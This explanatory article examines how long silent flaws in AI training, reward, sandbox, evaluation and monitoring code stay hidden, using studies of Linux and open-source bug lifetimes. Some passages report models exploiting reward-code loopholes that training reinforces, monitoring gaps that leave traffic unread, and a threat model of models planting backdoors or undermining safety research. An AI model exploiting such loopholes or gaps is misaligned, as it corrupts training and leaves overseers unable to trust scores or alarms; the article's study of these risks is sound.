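# How long do latent flaws in AI training and deployment code stay hidden?

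## What is a latent flaw in AI code, and why does its age matter?

A latent flaw is a defect in running code that nobody responsible for the code has yet noticed. Almost every large program has some, including the programs that train, test and run AI models. Developers introduce them in ordinary ways, such as using a wrong variable name, dropping a step during a rewrite, or misunderstanding what another team means by a number. Once someone corrects a faulty payroll program, it pays the right wages, but correcting a faulty training program does not change the models it has already produced.

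Many flaws are easy to find because the program stops. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts the bugs in neural-network software into crash bugs, which end in an exception, a hang or a memory error, and silent bugs, which produce wrong results without any of those symptoms. Silent failure is the wider term for wrong behaviour that causes no crash, error message or obviously bad metric. No universal test can catch silent bugs, because what counts as a correct result depends on the function, the input and the context. The problem is severe in training code, which Gwardys (2026) describes in *torchtest2* as numerical code whose correct output nobody knows beforehand, so a broken program may well train a model that is merely worse than it should be.

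Age matters because developers reuse training code. A flaw that stays in the code for a year can affect every model trained with it that year, and every decision based on tests of those models. A developer that cannot be confident its training went to plan cannot trust its safety assessments either, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). The essay argues that this could be fatal with more powerful systems, but considers the present danger much smaller because today's models "aren't very dangerous anyways". Anthropic's own judgement is similar. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, including one in reward code that affected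 three models. It rates none of them a significant safety risk at that level of capability, but concedes that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

### The code around a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that runs text through them. Developers write software to find the weights, and much can go wrong in that software that inspecting the model would not show. Gwardys found that testing a model before training could catch at most three of 18 silent training errors from an earlier research project, TrainCheck. Most of the errors in the TrainCheck study came from distributed training (spreading one run over many processors), compilers and frameworks.

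The data pipeline gathers text, cleans it, puts it into a standard format and feeds it to the model. A hidden defect there garbles or removes something the model should have learned from. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the data-processing code for SmolLM3, a small open model, deleted every system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The team found out by chatting with unfinished versions of the model. The training loop then shows the model a batch of data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. A defect in the loop can leave a model that learns, but less well than it should have. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on checking such code, reproduced eleven silent bugs from the issue pages of two Nvidia training libraries and found three new ones in the latest stable releases.

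In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes the cycle for models that act as agents. The model makes many attempts at a task in parallel, mixing written reasoning with commands that run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. When an attempt ends, a reward function scores it, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward code is the code that computes the score, including any grader, a program or language model that judges the attempt. If a defect makes this code reward the wrong behaviour, training makes the model better at that behaviour, and the recorded score goes up. The whole method depends on the condition, stated in *LEGO-RL* (2026), that a positive reward must correspond to a task the model really completed.

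Sandboxes can also have flaws that give the model or the grader a false account of what a command did, or that let the model reach systems it should not. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service, which supplied 3.1 million sandboxes to 122 training runs in two weeks. The version used in those runs could report a failed command as successful, and the records do not show how often it did.

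A test harness is the code that gives a model its test tasks, runs them and records the scores. A flaw in it produces scores that misrepresent what the model can do or how safely it behaves, and people base release decisions on those scores. The tests themselves can also be flawed. Yan and colleagues found that the official tests for two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, accepted an empty patch, a submission that changes nothing.

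The serving system runs the model for its users. A hidden defect in it can make a sound model answer badly, or make the model in use behave differently from the one that passed the tests. Serving code can also feed training. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, the model's attempts during training go through servers that outside programs call as they would a conventional serving engine. A fault in that layer could therefore, in principle, harm both training and the answers users get.

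The last stage is monitoring. At Anthropic, language models read a sample of the company's internal AI traffic and flag suspect transcripts. A second stage discards most of the flags, and researchers review around 50 transcripts a week by hand. If a defect leaves part of the traffic unread, the system raises fewer alarms, just as it would if the models were behaving well.

### Commits and the stages of a flaw's life

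Programmers keep source code under version control, a system that records changes to files over time and lets anyone on the project recall an earlier version. They record each finished set of edits as a commit, which stores the changes in the project's repository with a descriptive log entry and creates a new revision, as GNU's *VCS Concepts* explains. The history lets them see who introduced a problem and when, a benefit listed in Git's *About Version Control*.

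Two commits mark the ends of a flaw's life in the code. The bug-introducing commit is the recorded change that put the flaw into the project, and the fixing commit is the change that took it out. The time between them is the flaw's lifetime. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, apply this definition to security vulnerabilities and set it inside a longer sequence of five events:

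1. Someone introduces the flaw.
2. Someone finds it.
3. Someone discloses it publicly.
4. The developers publish a fix.
5. The last affected machine receives the fix.

The date a flaw was introduced is hard to establish, and researchers have several methods for doing so. The date of discovery can be even harder to establish, because a discovery may go unrecorded, whereas every commit is dated. The practical measure is therefore a flaw's lifetime, from introduction to repair, though this overstates the hidden period by including any time the developers knew about the flaw before they repaired it.

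A flaw also remains latent when an outsider finds it first and doesn't report it, since nobody responsible for the code knows about it. In reinforcement learning, the model can be the first to come across a flaw. An attempt that happens to exploit a loophole in the reward code scores well, and training reinforces it, perhaps long before an engineer reads the transcript.

AI work fits the five stages loosely. Large developers keep most of their training code private, so they may never publicly disclose its flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that the same is true of proprietary software whose vendor patches it silently. But the final stage matters even inside one company. Hugging Face runs its experiments on an internal fork (a separately edited copy) of its public training library, and a fix to one copy doesn't reach the other until someone transfers it.

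Some flaws sit in running code for years without having any effect. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input triggers it and active once it produces an error. They reserve "latent" for errors that are present but undetected. A latent flaw in AI code can be either a dormant fault or an active one whose errors nobody has detected. For example, a reward function that mishandles negative numbers is harmless until a task produces one, while a filter that deletes instructions does damage on every run and can still be missed.

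### Accidents, planted code and bad objectives

A latent flaw is accidental, meaning the code does something its author did not intend. Planted malicious code is different because its author intended the harm. Avižienis and colleagues put trapdoors, logic bombs and Trojan horses in this class. A badly chosen objective is also different, because the code does what its well-meaning author intended, but the intention turns out to have been unwise.

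OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example of a bad objective. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Investigators traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers without them. OpenAI reports no coding error. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but it also encouraged the models to mention creatures.

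The difference affects estimates of how long a problem will stay hidden. The record of past accidental flaws is some guide to future ones, but it is much less useful for predicting sabotage, because a saboteur chooses where to hide a flaw, possibly with knowledge of the checks. A reviewer who compares the code with its specification won't find a bad objective, because the two match. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise a well-meant bad decision as a fault only after the system has misbehaved.

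Risk analyses distinguish deliberate flaws from accidental ones, although a commit log doesn't show intent and attackers routinely exploit other people's accidents. Anthropic's report covers how a model might plant backdoors in code or undermine safety research, but excludes "honest mistakes" from its threat model. That analysis therefore doesn't cover accidental coding errors, although the same report mentions one.

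### Three measures of reach

In a hypothetical example, a lab trains models to repair software. After each attempt, the grading sandbox returns a record with two fields: `tests_finished`, the number of tests that ran to the end, and `tests_passed`, the number that gave the right result. The reward should be the share of tests passed. On 2 March an engineer reorganises the code, and the new version calculates the reward from `tests_finished` instead. A test that runs to the end and fails now earns as much as a test that passes.

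Nothing looks broken because repairs that crash or hang still score low. Scores therefore still vary between attempts, and they rise during training as the model learns to write code that does not crash. But training no longer favors code that gives the right answer. Another engineer notices the mistake on 14 September and commits the correction on 16 September.

The flaw had a lifetime of 198 calendar days and was hidden for 196 of them. Studies of ordinary software report lifetime in calendar time, and anyone with the repository can calculate it from the two commits.

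The number of training runs affected depends on what the lab was doing in those months. Suppose it started 40 runs with the faulty function, of which 37 were short experiments and three were long runs that led to released models A, B and C. The same 198 days might have affected no runs if the lab had spent the summer on other work, and even an error caught after nine days could have affected the lab's most important model if it was trained in that time. A run can also outlast the fix, because a commit changes the repository but not programs that are already running. If the run for model C began on 10 September with its own copy of the code, it will keep reading the wrong field until it ends in October, unless someone stops it. Exposure to the error also varies between affected runs, since software repair might supply half the attempts in one run and a fiftieth in another.

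Persistence in the weights is how long a flaw's effects last after the repair. The correction of 16 September changes only the rewards computed afterward, so models A, B and C stay as they are. If customers rely on model C until the following June, the effects last about nine months longer than the flaw. Suppose that in November the lab trains model D partly on transcripts that model C wrote. Model D was not trained with the faulty reward function, so it adds nothing to the count of runs touched, but it may still learn to write code that runs smoothly and gives wrong answers.

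The goblin habit in OpenAI's models shows that this last step is plausible. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that had caused the habit, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned them. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to reduce the habit. OpenAI does not say how much of the effect came from the reward itself and how much from recycled text. The habit began with a bad objective, but the effects of an accident could spread the same way.

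Anthropic describes a longer chain of inheritance. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Redwood Research raises the possibility that accidental errors also pass down this way, since later models might partly inherit a distorted way of reasoning from the models that supply their first examples. It also warns that further training can make a problem harder to notice without making it harmless.

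This makes persistence the hardest of the three to quantify. A developer can use job logs to find which runs loaded a faulty file. To learn how the file affected a model, the developer would need a comparison, ideally an otherwise identical model trained on corrected code, and at the largest scale that means paying for the training twice. Anthropic knows that its reward-code error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, but does not know whether it significantly affected the model's reasoning.

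## How do researchers work out when a flaw was introduced?

Researchers start from the commit that fixed the flaw, which is usually easy to find because its developer described it as a fix. They then search backwards for the commit that introduced the flaw, which is harder to find because it looked like ordinary work at the time and its log entry doesn't mention the flaw. They most often use `git blame`, a command that lists the commit that last changed each line of a file, along with its author and date.

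In the reward-code example above, the correction of 16 September replaced `tests_finished` with `tests_passed` on one line. Running `git blame` on that line as it stood just before the correction would correctly return the commit of 2 March, which introduced the flaw. If another engineer had renamed a variable on the same line in June, the command would return the June commit instead, and the flaw would look three months younger than it was.

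### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, automated this search with a procedure that later researchers call SZZ, after the three surnames. Their program matches a fix to a bug report, usually through a report number in the log entry. It lists the lines that the fix changed or deleted and finds the last commit to change each one before the fix. Then it compares the dates of those commits with the date of the report, because a change made after the report could not have caused the reported bug. In the paper's illustration, a fix touches three lines, last changed on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003. Someone reported the bug on 3 April, which rules out the May and June changes and leaves the February one, in which a developer had written a division by zero.

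SZZ assumes that the lines removed in a fix are the lines that introduced the bug. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, give a counterexample in which a developer writes a function that fails to check its inputs, and the fix adds the check. The fix deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. The same would happen if someone dropped a step from a training script during a rewrite and a colleague later put it back. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), which covers 76,046 pairs of fixing and bug-introducing commits in the Linux kernel, found that SZZ could not trace 17.47% of the fixing commits. The cause can also lie in another file, for example when a developer renames a function and forgets to update the code that calls it.

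Two decades of refinements to the 2005 method, such as ignoring changes to comments and formatting, helped only modestly. Researchers score these methods with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a method names wrong commits or misses right ones. Risse and Böhme tested methods on Linux fixes whose authors had named the commit that introduced the flaw. The 2005 method scored 0.54 and the best method of 2025 scored 0.64. An AI coding agent that searched the history of the repaired files scored 0.81.

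In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a whole repository and no search procedure. It scored 0.771 on 79 Java bugs, compared with 0.392 for basic SZZ, and cost an average of 17 cents a run. In most runs it looked through the commit history for relevant changes and then inspected the code in the likely ones. It rarely used `git blame`.

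The agent and the answer key disagreed on 22 of those bugs. Kondo and colleagues examined these cases and found the agent wrong in six and the key, which came from developers' own statements, wrong in seven. Most of the rest were ambiguous. In four of the ambiguous cases, one commit introduced a flaw that did no harm until a later commit changed how the program used the code. Either date could reasonably count as the start of the flaw's life. The later date is more useful to a developer who wants to know which models the flaw affected, because the flaw had no effect on runs before then.

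A single vulnerability can come from several commits. For example, one CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities) covers missing checks in several Linux Bluetooth drivers and goes back to five commits spread over eight years. In such cases, Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the earliest introducing commit to the last fixing commit, which gives the longest possible lifetime.

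### Estimating a date instead of a commit

Researchers can estimate a flaw's lifetime without identifying the commit that introduced it, because they need only a date. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson ran `git blame` on every line that a security fix deleted or modified, and took the most recent date. If any of those lines carried the flaw, it was introduced no later than that date, so the method gives a minimum lifetime. Li and Paxson checked 25 fixes by hand and found only one that did not touch the originally insecure code. But they had to exclude the 22.8% of fixing commits that only add lines. The method also dated 6.5% of vulnerabilities to less than ten days before the fix, because someone had recently edited the same code.

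VCCFinder, a 2015 tool by Perl and colleagues for spotting risky commits, also looks at the code around lines that a fix adds. It picks the commit that comes up most often. Alexopoulos and colleagues kept this broader search but averaged the dates instead of picking a winner. They skip comments, blank lines and tests, then run `git blame` on each removed line and on the lines before and after most added code. A commit that comes up more often gets more weight:

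d = r + [b₁(d₁ − r) + b₂(d₂ − r) + … + bₙ(dₙ − r)] / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here d is the estimated date of introduction, d₁ to dₙ are the dates of the blamed commits, and b₁ to bₙ are how many times each commit was blamed. The reference date r can be any day, since it is only used to turn dates into numbers.

Suppose `git blame` returns three commits for one fix. Commit A is 1,000 days older than the fix and comes up five times, B is 400 days older and comes up three times, and C is 100 days older and comes up twice. With the day of the fix as r, the estimate is (5 × −1,000 + 3 × −400 + 2 × −100) / 10 = −640, or 640 days before the fix. Li and Paxson's rule would give 100 days, assuming the fix deleted a line from C, and VCCFinder's choice of commit A would give 1,000. The errors depend on which commit was really to blame:

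| True origin | Li and Paxson: 100 days | VCCFinder: 1,000 days | Weighted average: 640 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,000 days) | 900 too short | exact | 360 too short |
| B (400 days) | 300 too short | 600 too long | 240 too long |
| C (100 days) | exact | 900 too long | 540 too long |

The weighted average is wrong in every row, and it may fall on a day when nobody changed anything. But its largest error is 540 days, compared with 900 days for each of the others.

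Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the methods on 1,171 CVEs in Linux, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. Maintainers or researchers had already traced the origins of these flaws, and their true average lifetime was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's minimum was 347 days too short on average, and the weighted average was 117 days too long. The two methods' averages for the same flaws therefore differ by 464 days, or about 15 months.

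The VCCFinder paper reported 96% accuracy in identifying the commit that introduced a flaw, based on a manual check of a sample of results. Against the traced CVEs, VCCFinder identified the right commit only about 40% of the time. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of recognising such commits by eye. But when they adapted VCCFinder's rule to estimate dates, it overestimated the average lifetime by only 129 days.

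A method that usually picks the wrong commit can still produce a good average because its errors go in both directions and largely cancel. The weighted average's errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so it is nearly useless for dating a single flaw. For the mean of 20 flaws, Alexopoulos and colleagues calculate a margin of error of ±395 days at 95% confidence, which falls to ±250 days for 50 flaws and ±176 for 100. They treat 20 flaws as the minimum for any measurement.

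A larger sample averages out random error, but not any tendency of the method to give dates that are too early. Alexopoulos and colleagues assume that this systematic error is zero when they calculate those margins, although it was 163 days for the Linux CVEs. They also had too few traced flaws in languages other than C and C++ to check the method on those languages. An AI developer could run the same calculation on its private training code, much of which is likely to be in Python, but it would first have to trace a set of its own flaws by hand to learn how far off the estimates are.

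### The "Fixes:" tag in Linux

Linux developers often record the origin of a bug themselves, by adding a line to the fix's commit message with "Fixes:" and the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug. A documentation patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2014) explains that this tag helps reviewers and lets maintainers work out which older versions need the fix, so developers have a practical reason to get it right.

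Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected every `Fixes:` tag she could find in the kernel's history up to January 2026. She subtracted the date of the commit that introduced each bug from the date of the commit that fixed it, which gave her 125,183 records without guessing from `git blame`. But only about 28% of the roughly 448,000 commits that mention "fix" carry a proper tag. Qu warns that the tagged bugs are the well-documented ones and tend to be more serious.

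The 28% probably understates the share of real bug fixes that carry the tag, since developers also write "fix" when they correct a spelling mistake. Coverage also seems better in newer code. In *checkpatch*, Carpenter proposed adding an automatic test for missing tags to the kernel's patch-checking script, and tried it on the 500 latest commits in a development version. 93 had tags, and the test flagged only nine of the others. But it looks for only a few telltale signs, so it will miss some untagged fixes.

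Tags can be wrong, as Kondo and colleagues found with developers' statements in Java projects. Tags also cannot point to commits from before April 2005, when the kernel moved to Git and its existing code was added in one commit. Any older bug seems to date from then. The longest lifetime in Qu's data is 20.7 years, almost exactly the time from that commit to her search, so that bug may well be older.

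### Survival curves and missing flaws

A survival curve shows the share of flaws still in the code at each age. Its steepness depends on the detection rate, the chance per unit of time that someone finds a flaw that is still hidden. If the detection rate stays constant, the same fraction of the remaining flaws disappears each year. If people find the easy flaws first, the curve drops quickly and then flattens.

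Suppose a team knows of ten flaws and fixes four within a year of their introduction, so the curve falls to 60%. Two of the other six are only a year old, so the team leaves them out of the calculation for the second year. It fixes one of the remaining four during their second year, which leaves 75% of those four, and the curve falls to 45% (60% × 75%). Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Counting five fixes out of ten would have given 50%, because it treats the two young flaws as if they had lasted two years without a fix.

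The two young flaws are an example of right-censoring, the gap in the data left by flaws whose full lifetimes are not yet known. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) use the Kaplan–Meier estimate to account for kernel vulnerabilities that some long-term versions of Linux had not yet patched. This is possible because they know those vulnerabilities exist. "Fixes:" tags cover only bugs that developers have already fixed, so a researcher who collects them has no count of the bugs that remain.

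For *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, an article on the news site LWN, Corbet (2022) counted tags in the Linux kernel that link bugs to the versions that introduced them. By December 2022, developers had traced 1,287 bugs to version 5.5, which was nearly three years old, but only 242 to version 6.0, which was two months old. Corbet considers the recent numbers "clearly too low" because many of the newer version's bugs had not been found yet.

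### Did Linux developers really get faster?

Qu reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from zero for those introduced in 2010 to 31% for 2014, 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022. She notes that average lifetimes for recent bugs are misleading because of right-censoring, and considers the share found within a year a fairer comparison. She calls the rise "real progress" and thinks better automatic testing and more reviewers probably caused it.

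Qu's figure for 2010 can't serve as the starting point, because the tag her data relies on did not yet exist. Corbet traces the first commit with a tag in the current form to October 2013. LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, the table behind his article, has no tagged fixes before version 3.12, the release that contained that commit. Earlier fixes are therefore missing from Qu's data, and a bug introduced in 2010 could enter it only after going unfixed for more than two and a half years. Her figure for bugs fixed within a year would be 0% for 2010 however fast developers had worked.

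The 2014 figure must be too low as well. Bugs from that year that were fixed within twelve months were fixed in 2014 or 2015, when fewer developers tagged their fixes. Slower fixes came later, when tagging was more common, so they are overrepresented among tagged fixes. LWN counts 104 tags in version 3.13, 239 in 4.0 and 2,112 in 6.0. Corbet thinks growing discipline about tagging almost certainly accounts for some of the increase.

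Tags were common by 2018, though their use was still growing, so the rise from 54% to 69% is harder to explain this way. Right-censoring can explain it. Qu's percentages are shares of the bugs found by January 2026, when developers had had seven or eight years to find bugs introduced in 2018 but only three or four to find those from 2022. The count therefore leaves out 2022 bugs that take longer to find. Including them would lower that year's percentage.

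Invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose developers introduce 100 bugs every year and always find 40 within the first year, another 18 by the age of three and a half, and another 16 by the age of seven and a half. In January 2026, a researcher would know of 74 bugs from 2018, of which 40 (54%) were found within a year, and 58 bugs from 2022, of which 40 (69%) were found within a year. These percentages match Qu's figures, even though the developers in this example never got faster at finding bugs.

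Developers may still have become faster at finding bugs. Qu points to Syzkaller, an automatic kernel tester released in 2015, and Corbet also suggests better testing as a reason fixes might be overtaking new bugs. A better comparison would allow the same amount of time for finding bugs from both years. It could include only the bugs that developers fixed within three years and calculate the share they fixed within one. Qu does not give this figure, so her table does not establish that detection has become faster.

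### The date of repair and the flaws nobody finds

Qu describes a bug's lifetime as the time it hides before discovery, but she calculates it up to the repair. In the example from Śliwerski and colleagues, someone reported the bug on 3 April and the fix came after 10 June, so the developers had known about it for at least 68 days. This matters little for serious kernel flaws, since developers typically patch a confirmed vulnerability within hours or days, according to Przymus and colleagues. An incomplete fix can make the date of discovery much more uncertain. Qu describes a kernel developer who noticed a missing check in January 2024, could not make the code crash, and committed a cautious repair. The kernel got a full fix only after a security researcher found a way around that repair a year later.

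These datasets include only the flaws that somebody found, so any average lifetime calculated from them depends on how hard people looked. When developers clear out old bugs, the average rises. Qu found that bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted a mean of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years for the whole history, because developers that year were also fixing very old ones. If a team catches its obvious errors within a week and never searches for the others, the average lifetime in its records will be a few days.

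## How long do flaws last in ordinary software?

Half of the recorded bugs in the Linux kernel lasted less than nine months, but half of its recorded security vulnerabilities lasted more than three and a half years. Average vulnerability lifetimes in other large open-source projects range from about two to almost nine years. These projects are the best available baseline for AI developers' private training code. The figures depend heavily on which flaws researchers count and what they treat as the start of a flaw's lifetime.

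### Vulnerabilities in eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 CVEs that they could link to a fixing commit, in 11 projects written mainly in C or C++, and dated most of them with their weighted average. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days (4.1 years) and the median was 1,078 days (3.0 years). Projects differed by a factor of four:

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
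|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox (browser) | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux (kernel) | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP (programming language) | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump (network traffic analyser) | 3,169 | 3,236 |

The reasons for these differences are unclear. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that security procedures and how quickly developers rewrite code may both matter.

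The lifetimes fit an exponential curve, in which the share of flaws still unfixed after t days is e^(−t/1,501). That share is 78% after a year, so about 22% of the remaining flaws are found each year. A flaw that has been hidden for five years is as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced yesterday.

The curve predicts a median of 1,041 days, close to the actual median, and fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. Beyond that, there are fewer flaws than it predicts because much of the code is not old enough to contain them. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider their results consistent with the view that all vulnerabilities in a project are equally hard to find and are discovered in random order.

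### Different clocks and different counts

Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects and found much shorter lifetimes, with a median of 511 days and a mean of 948. One reason is that they count from the last commit that contributed to a flaw, when the flaw was complete. They traced 61% of the vulnerabilities to more than one commit, and in those cases the first and last commits were 1,520 days apart on average. Counting from the first commit would therefore raise the overall mean to about 1,870 days (948 + 0.61 × 1,520). This estimate is rough because a manual check found that about a third of the commits they had identified did not contribute to the flaw.

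Developers often edit a file repeatedly without noticing the flaw in it. The median vulnerability in this study survived nine changes to the affected files. One in Civetweb, a small web server, survived 1,692 changes to a file of more than 19,000 lines before developers fixed it by changing two comparisons.

Przymus and colleagues report the longest typical lifetime, a median of 1,976 days (5.4 years) from introduction to fix for 6,464 CVEs in six long-term versions of Linux. More than 89% of the fixes came over a year after the flaw was introduced, and only 1.4% came within a month.

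These percentages describe 32,857 records, not 6,464 separate flaws. An old vulnerability present in all six versions appears at least six times, while a recent one may appear once, so the median overstates the lifetime of a typical vulnerability. The median ranged from 1,112 days in version 6.12 to 2,677 days in version 5.4. Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer versions receive fixes sooner. But version 5.4 came out five years before 6.12, so most of its flaws must be older, and it would show longer lifetimes even if maintainers patched every version on the same day.

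### Why are vulnerabilities getting older?

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year rose by about 43 days per year. The rise was clear in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server, but the average lifetime fell slightly in Firefox.

The optimistic explanation is that developers are introducing fewer vulnerabilities than they fix, so a growing share of their fixes are for old ones. A prominent kernel developer offered this explanation in 2010, when new analysis tools were turning up very old vulnerabilities. The pessimistic explanation is that developers introduce vulnerabilities as fast as ever, and the flaws age along with the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the pessimistic explanation is more likely, because clearing a backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, which stayed exponential. They also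 found that vulnerability lifetimes closely followed the average age of the code. In Firefox, neither was increasing.

A project's age alone can produce the rise. Suppose developers start a new project, add flaws at a steady rate, and find 22% of the hidden ones each year. The flaws they find when the project is five years old will have lasted 2.0 years on average, because none can be older than the project. At ten years the average will be 3.1 years, and at fifteen it will be 3.7. Over those ten years, the average rises by about 60 days a year, although the developers have become neither better nor worse at finding flaws.

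Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the age of Chromium's code was rising faster than the lifetimes of its vulnerabilities, a hopeful sign that the oldest code might be running out of them. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) reports that Linux had not reached that point by 2026, when AI tools came into wide use and code five to ten years old began to receive four to six times the usual number of fixes.

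### Easy bugs and hard bugs

A constant detection rate does not fit bugs in general. The 125,183 Linux bugs Qu studied had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years but a median of 0.7 years. If the detection rate were constant, the median would be about 69% of the mean, or 1.5 years. The table compares her measurements with two calculations. One assumes a single group of bugs with a mean lifetime of 2.1 years. The other assumes that 57% of bugs are easy to find, with a mean lifetime of 0.45 years, and 43% are hard to find, with a mean of 4.3 years.

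| | Measured by Qu | Calculated: one group | Calculated: two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| Fixed within a year | 57% | 38% | 60% |
| Lasted over five years | 13.5% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Lasted over ten years | 4.2% | 0.9% | 4.2% |

The single-group model predicts too few short-lived bugs and too few very old ones. Right-censoring, which leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, cannot explain the mismatch, since including those bugs would make the tail even longer. The two-group model fits well, but its numbers were chosen to match the data, so the fit does not prove that exactly two kinds of bug exist. Detection rates might also fall because developers stop looking at old code.

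Bug lifetimes in Qu's data vary by area. Bugs lasted an average of 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, and 1.4 years in graphics code. They lasted 4.0 years in SCTP, a niche network protocol, and 4.2 years in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles. She thinks the niche code gets less testing.

Beale measured how often Linux fixes themselves needed fixing. In 2025, fixes less than a month old received further fixes at a rate of 275 per thousand a year. The rate was 9.7 for fixes one to three years old and 2.0 for those five to eleven years old. It fell by a factor of 28 over roughly the first two years, but by a factor of only five over the next six. If defects were detected at a constant rate, the rate of further fixes would fall by the same fraction every year. Beale shows that the measured pattern would occur if some defects were thousands of times harder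 to find than others, with every level of difficulty in between. Developers also rewrite or delete old code, which may account for part of the decline.

The same long tail appears outside Linux. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) studied 16 Java and Python projects, including the neural-network library Keras and the data-analysis library pandas, which are closer to AI training code than a kernel is. Many bugs disappeared on the day they were introduced. Among the rest, the most common lifetimes were about four to eight months in the Python projects and eight to seventeen months in the Java ones. An exponential curve fitted the data roughly but underestimated the number of long-lived bugs.

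Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested how well the exponential curve predicts bug fixes. They studied bugs present in 17 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects on 1 January 2025 that maintainers fixed in the next 18 months. They fitted several curves to the first half of each project's sequence of fixes and used them to predict the second half, in which maintainers fixed 1,049 of the bugs. The exponential curve predicted 928, and a lognormal curve, which has a much longer tail, predicted 1,008.

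The curves give very different estimates of how many bugs remain. Extended indefinitely, the exponential curve gives a total of about 13,000 bugs in those projects, and the lognormal gives about 748,000. Paina and colleagues conclude that their data do not put an upper limit on the number of bugs present at the start.

Code that has been in use for a while can still contain long-lasting bugs. In the two-group calculation, 85% of the bugs that survive their first year are hard ones, and the survivors last almost four more years on average. If AI training code follows the same pattern, which is an extrapolation, a flaw that survives its first year could easily outlast several generations of models.

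### Why do Linux vulnerabilities last longer than Linux bugs?

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that Linux vulnerabilities lasted 4.7 years on average, more than twice the 2.1 years Qu found for Linux bugs in general. Part of the gap comes from how they dated the flaws. The 885 Linux vulnerabilities with traced origins lasted an average of 1,331 days, or 3.6 years. That figure is more comparable to Qu's, which also relied on named commits, but it is still a year and a half longer.

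Flaws that last for years probably spend most of that time undiscovered rather than awaiting repair. *SoK* (2026), a review of how kernel bugs get from discovery to repair, gives a median of 35 days and a mean of 138 days between a bug's first recorded crash and its fix, though these figures cover only bugs that caused crashes.

A better explanation is that CVEs leave out many bugs that developers catch early. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that a bug fixed before the next release often never gets a CVE. Przymus and colleagues report that the kernel's own CVE team, which took over the job in 2024, reviews commits that go into stable releases. In the two-group calculation, leaving out every bug fixed within three months raises the mean from 2.1 to 2.8 years, closing about half of the remaining gap.

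The same step raises the median only to about 1.2 years. Beale found that the median age of bugs behind CVE fixes was between 3.1 and 3.4 years in 2022–2025, so vulnerabilities are probably also harder to notice. Users notice a bug that breaks a feature, but a missing check on the length of a network message may do nothing until someone sends a malformed one.

Qu's sample may also lean towards young bugs. A developer fixing last week's change knows which commit to name in the tag, but finding the commit behind a ten-year-old mistake takes work. Nobody has measured how much this lowers her average.

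Errors that stop an AI training run resemble the bugs that developers catch early. Silent failures are more like vulnerabilities, because normal use does not reveal them, so the longer lifetimes of vulnerabilities are probably the better guide to how long these failures stay hidden.

### Do some kinds of flaw hide longer?

Qu found that race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average. These errors occur only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order, so a test can run the faulty code many times without triggering them. Bugs in which the program follows an empty pointer, which usually causes a crash, lasted 2.2 years.

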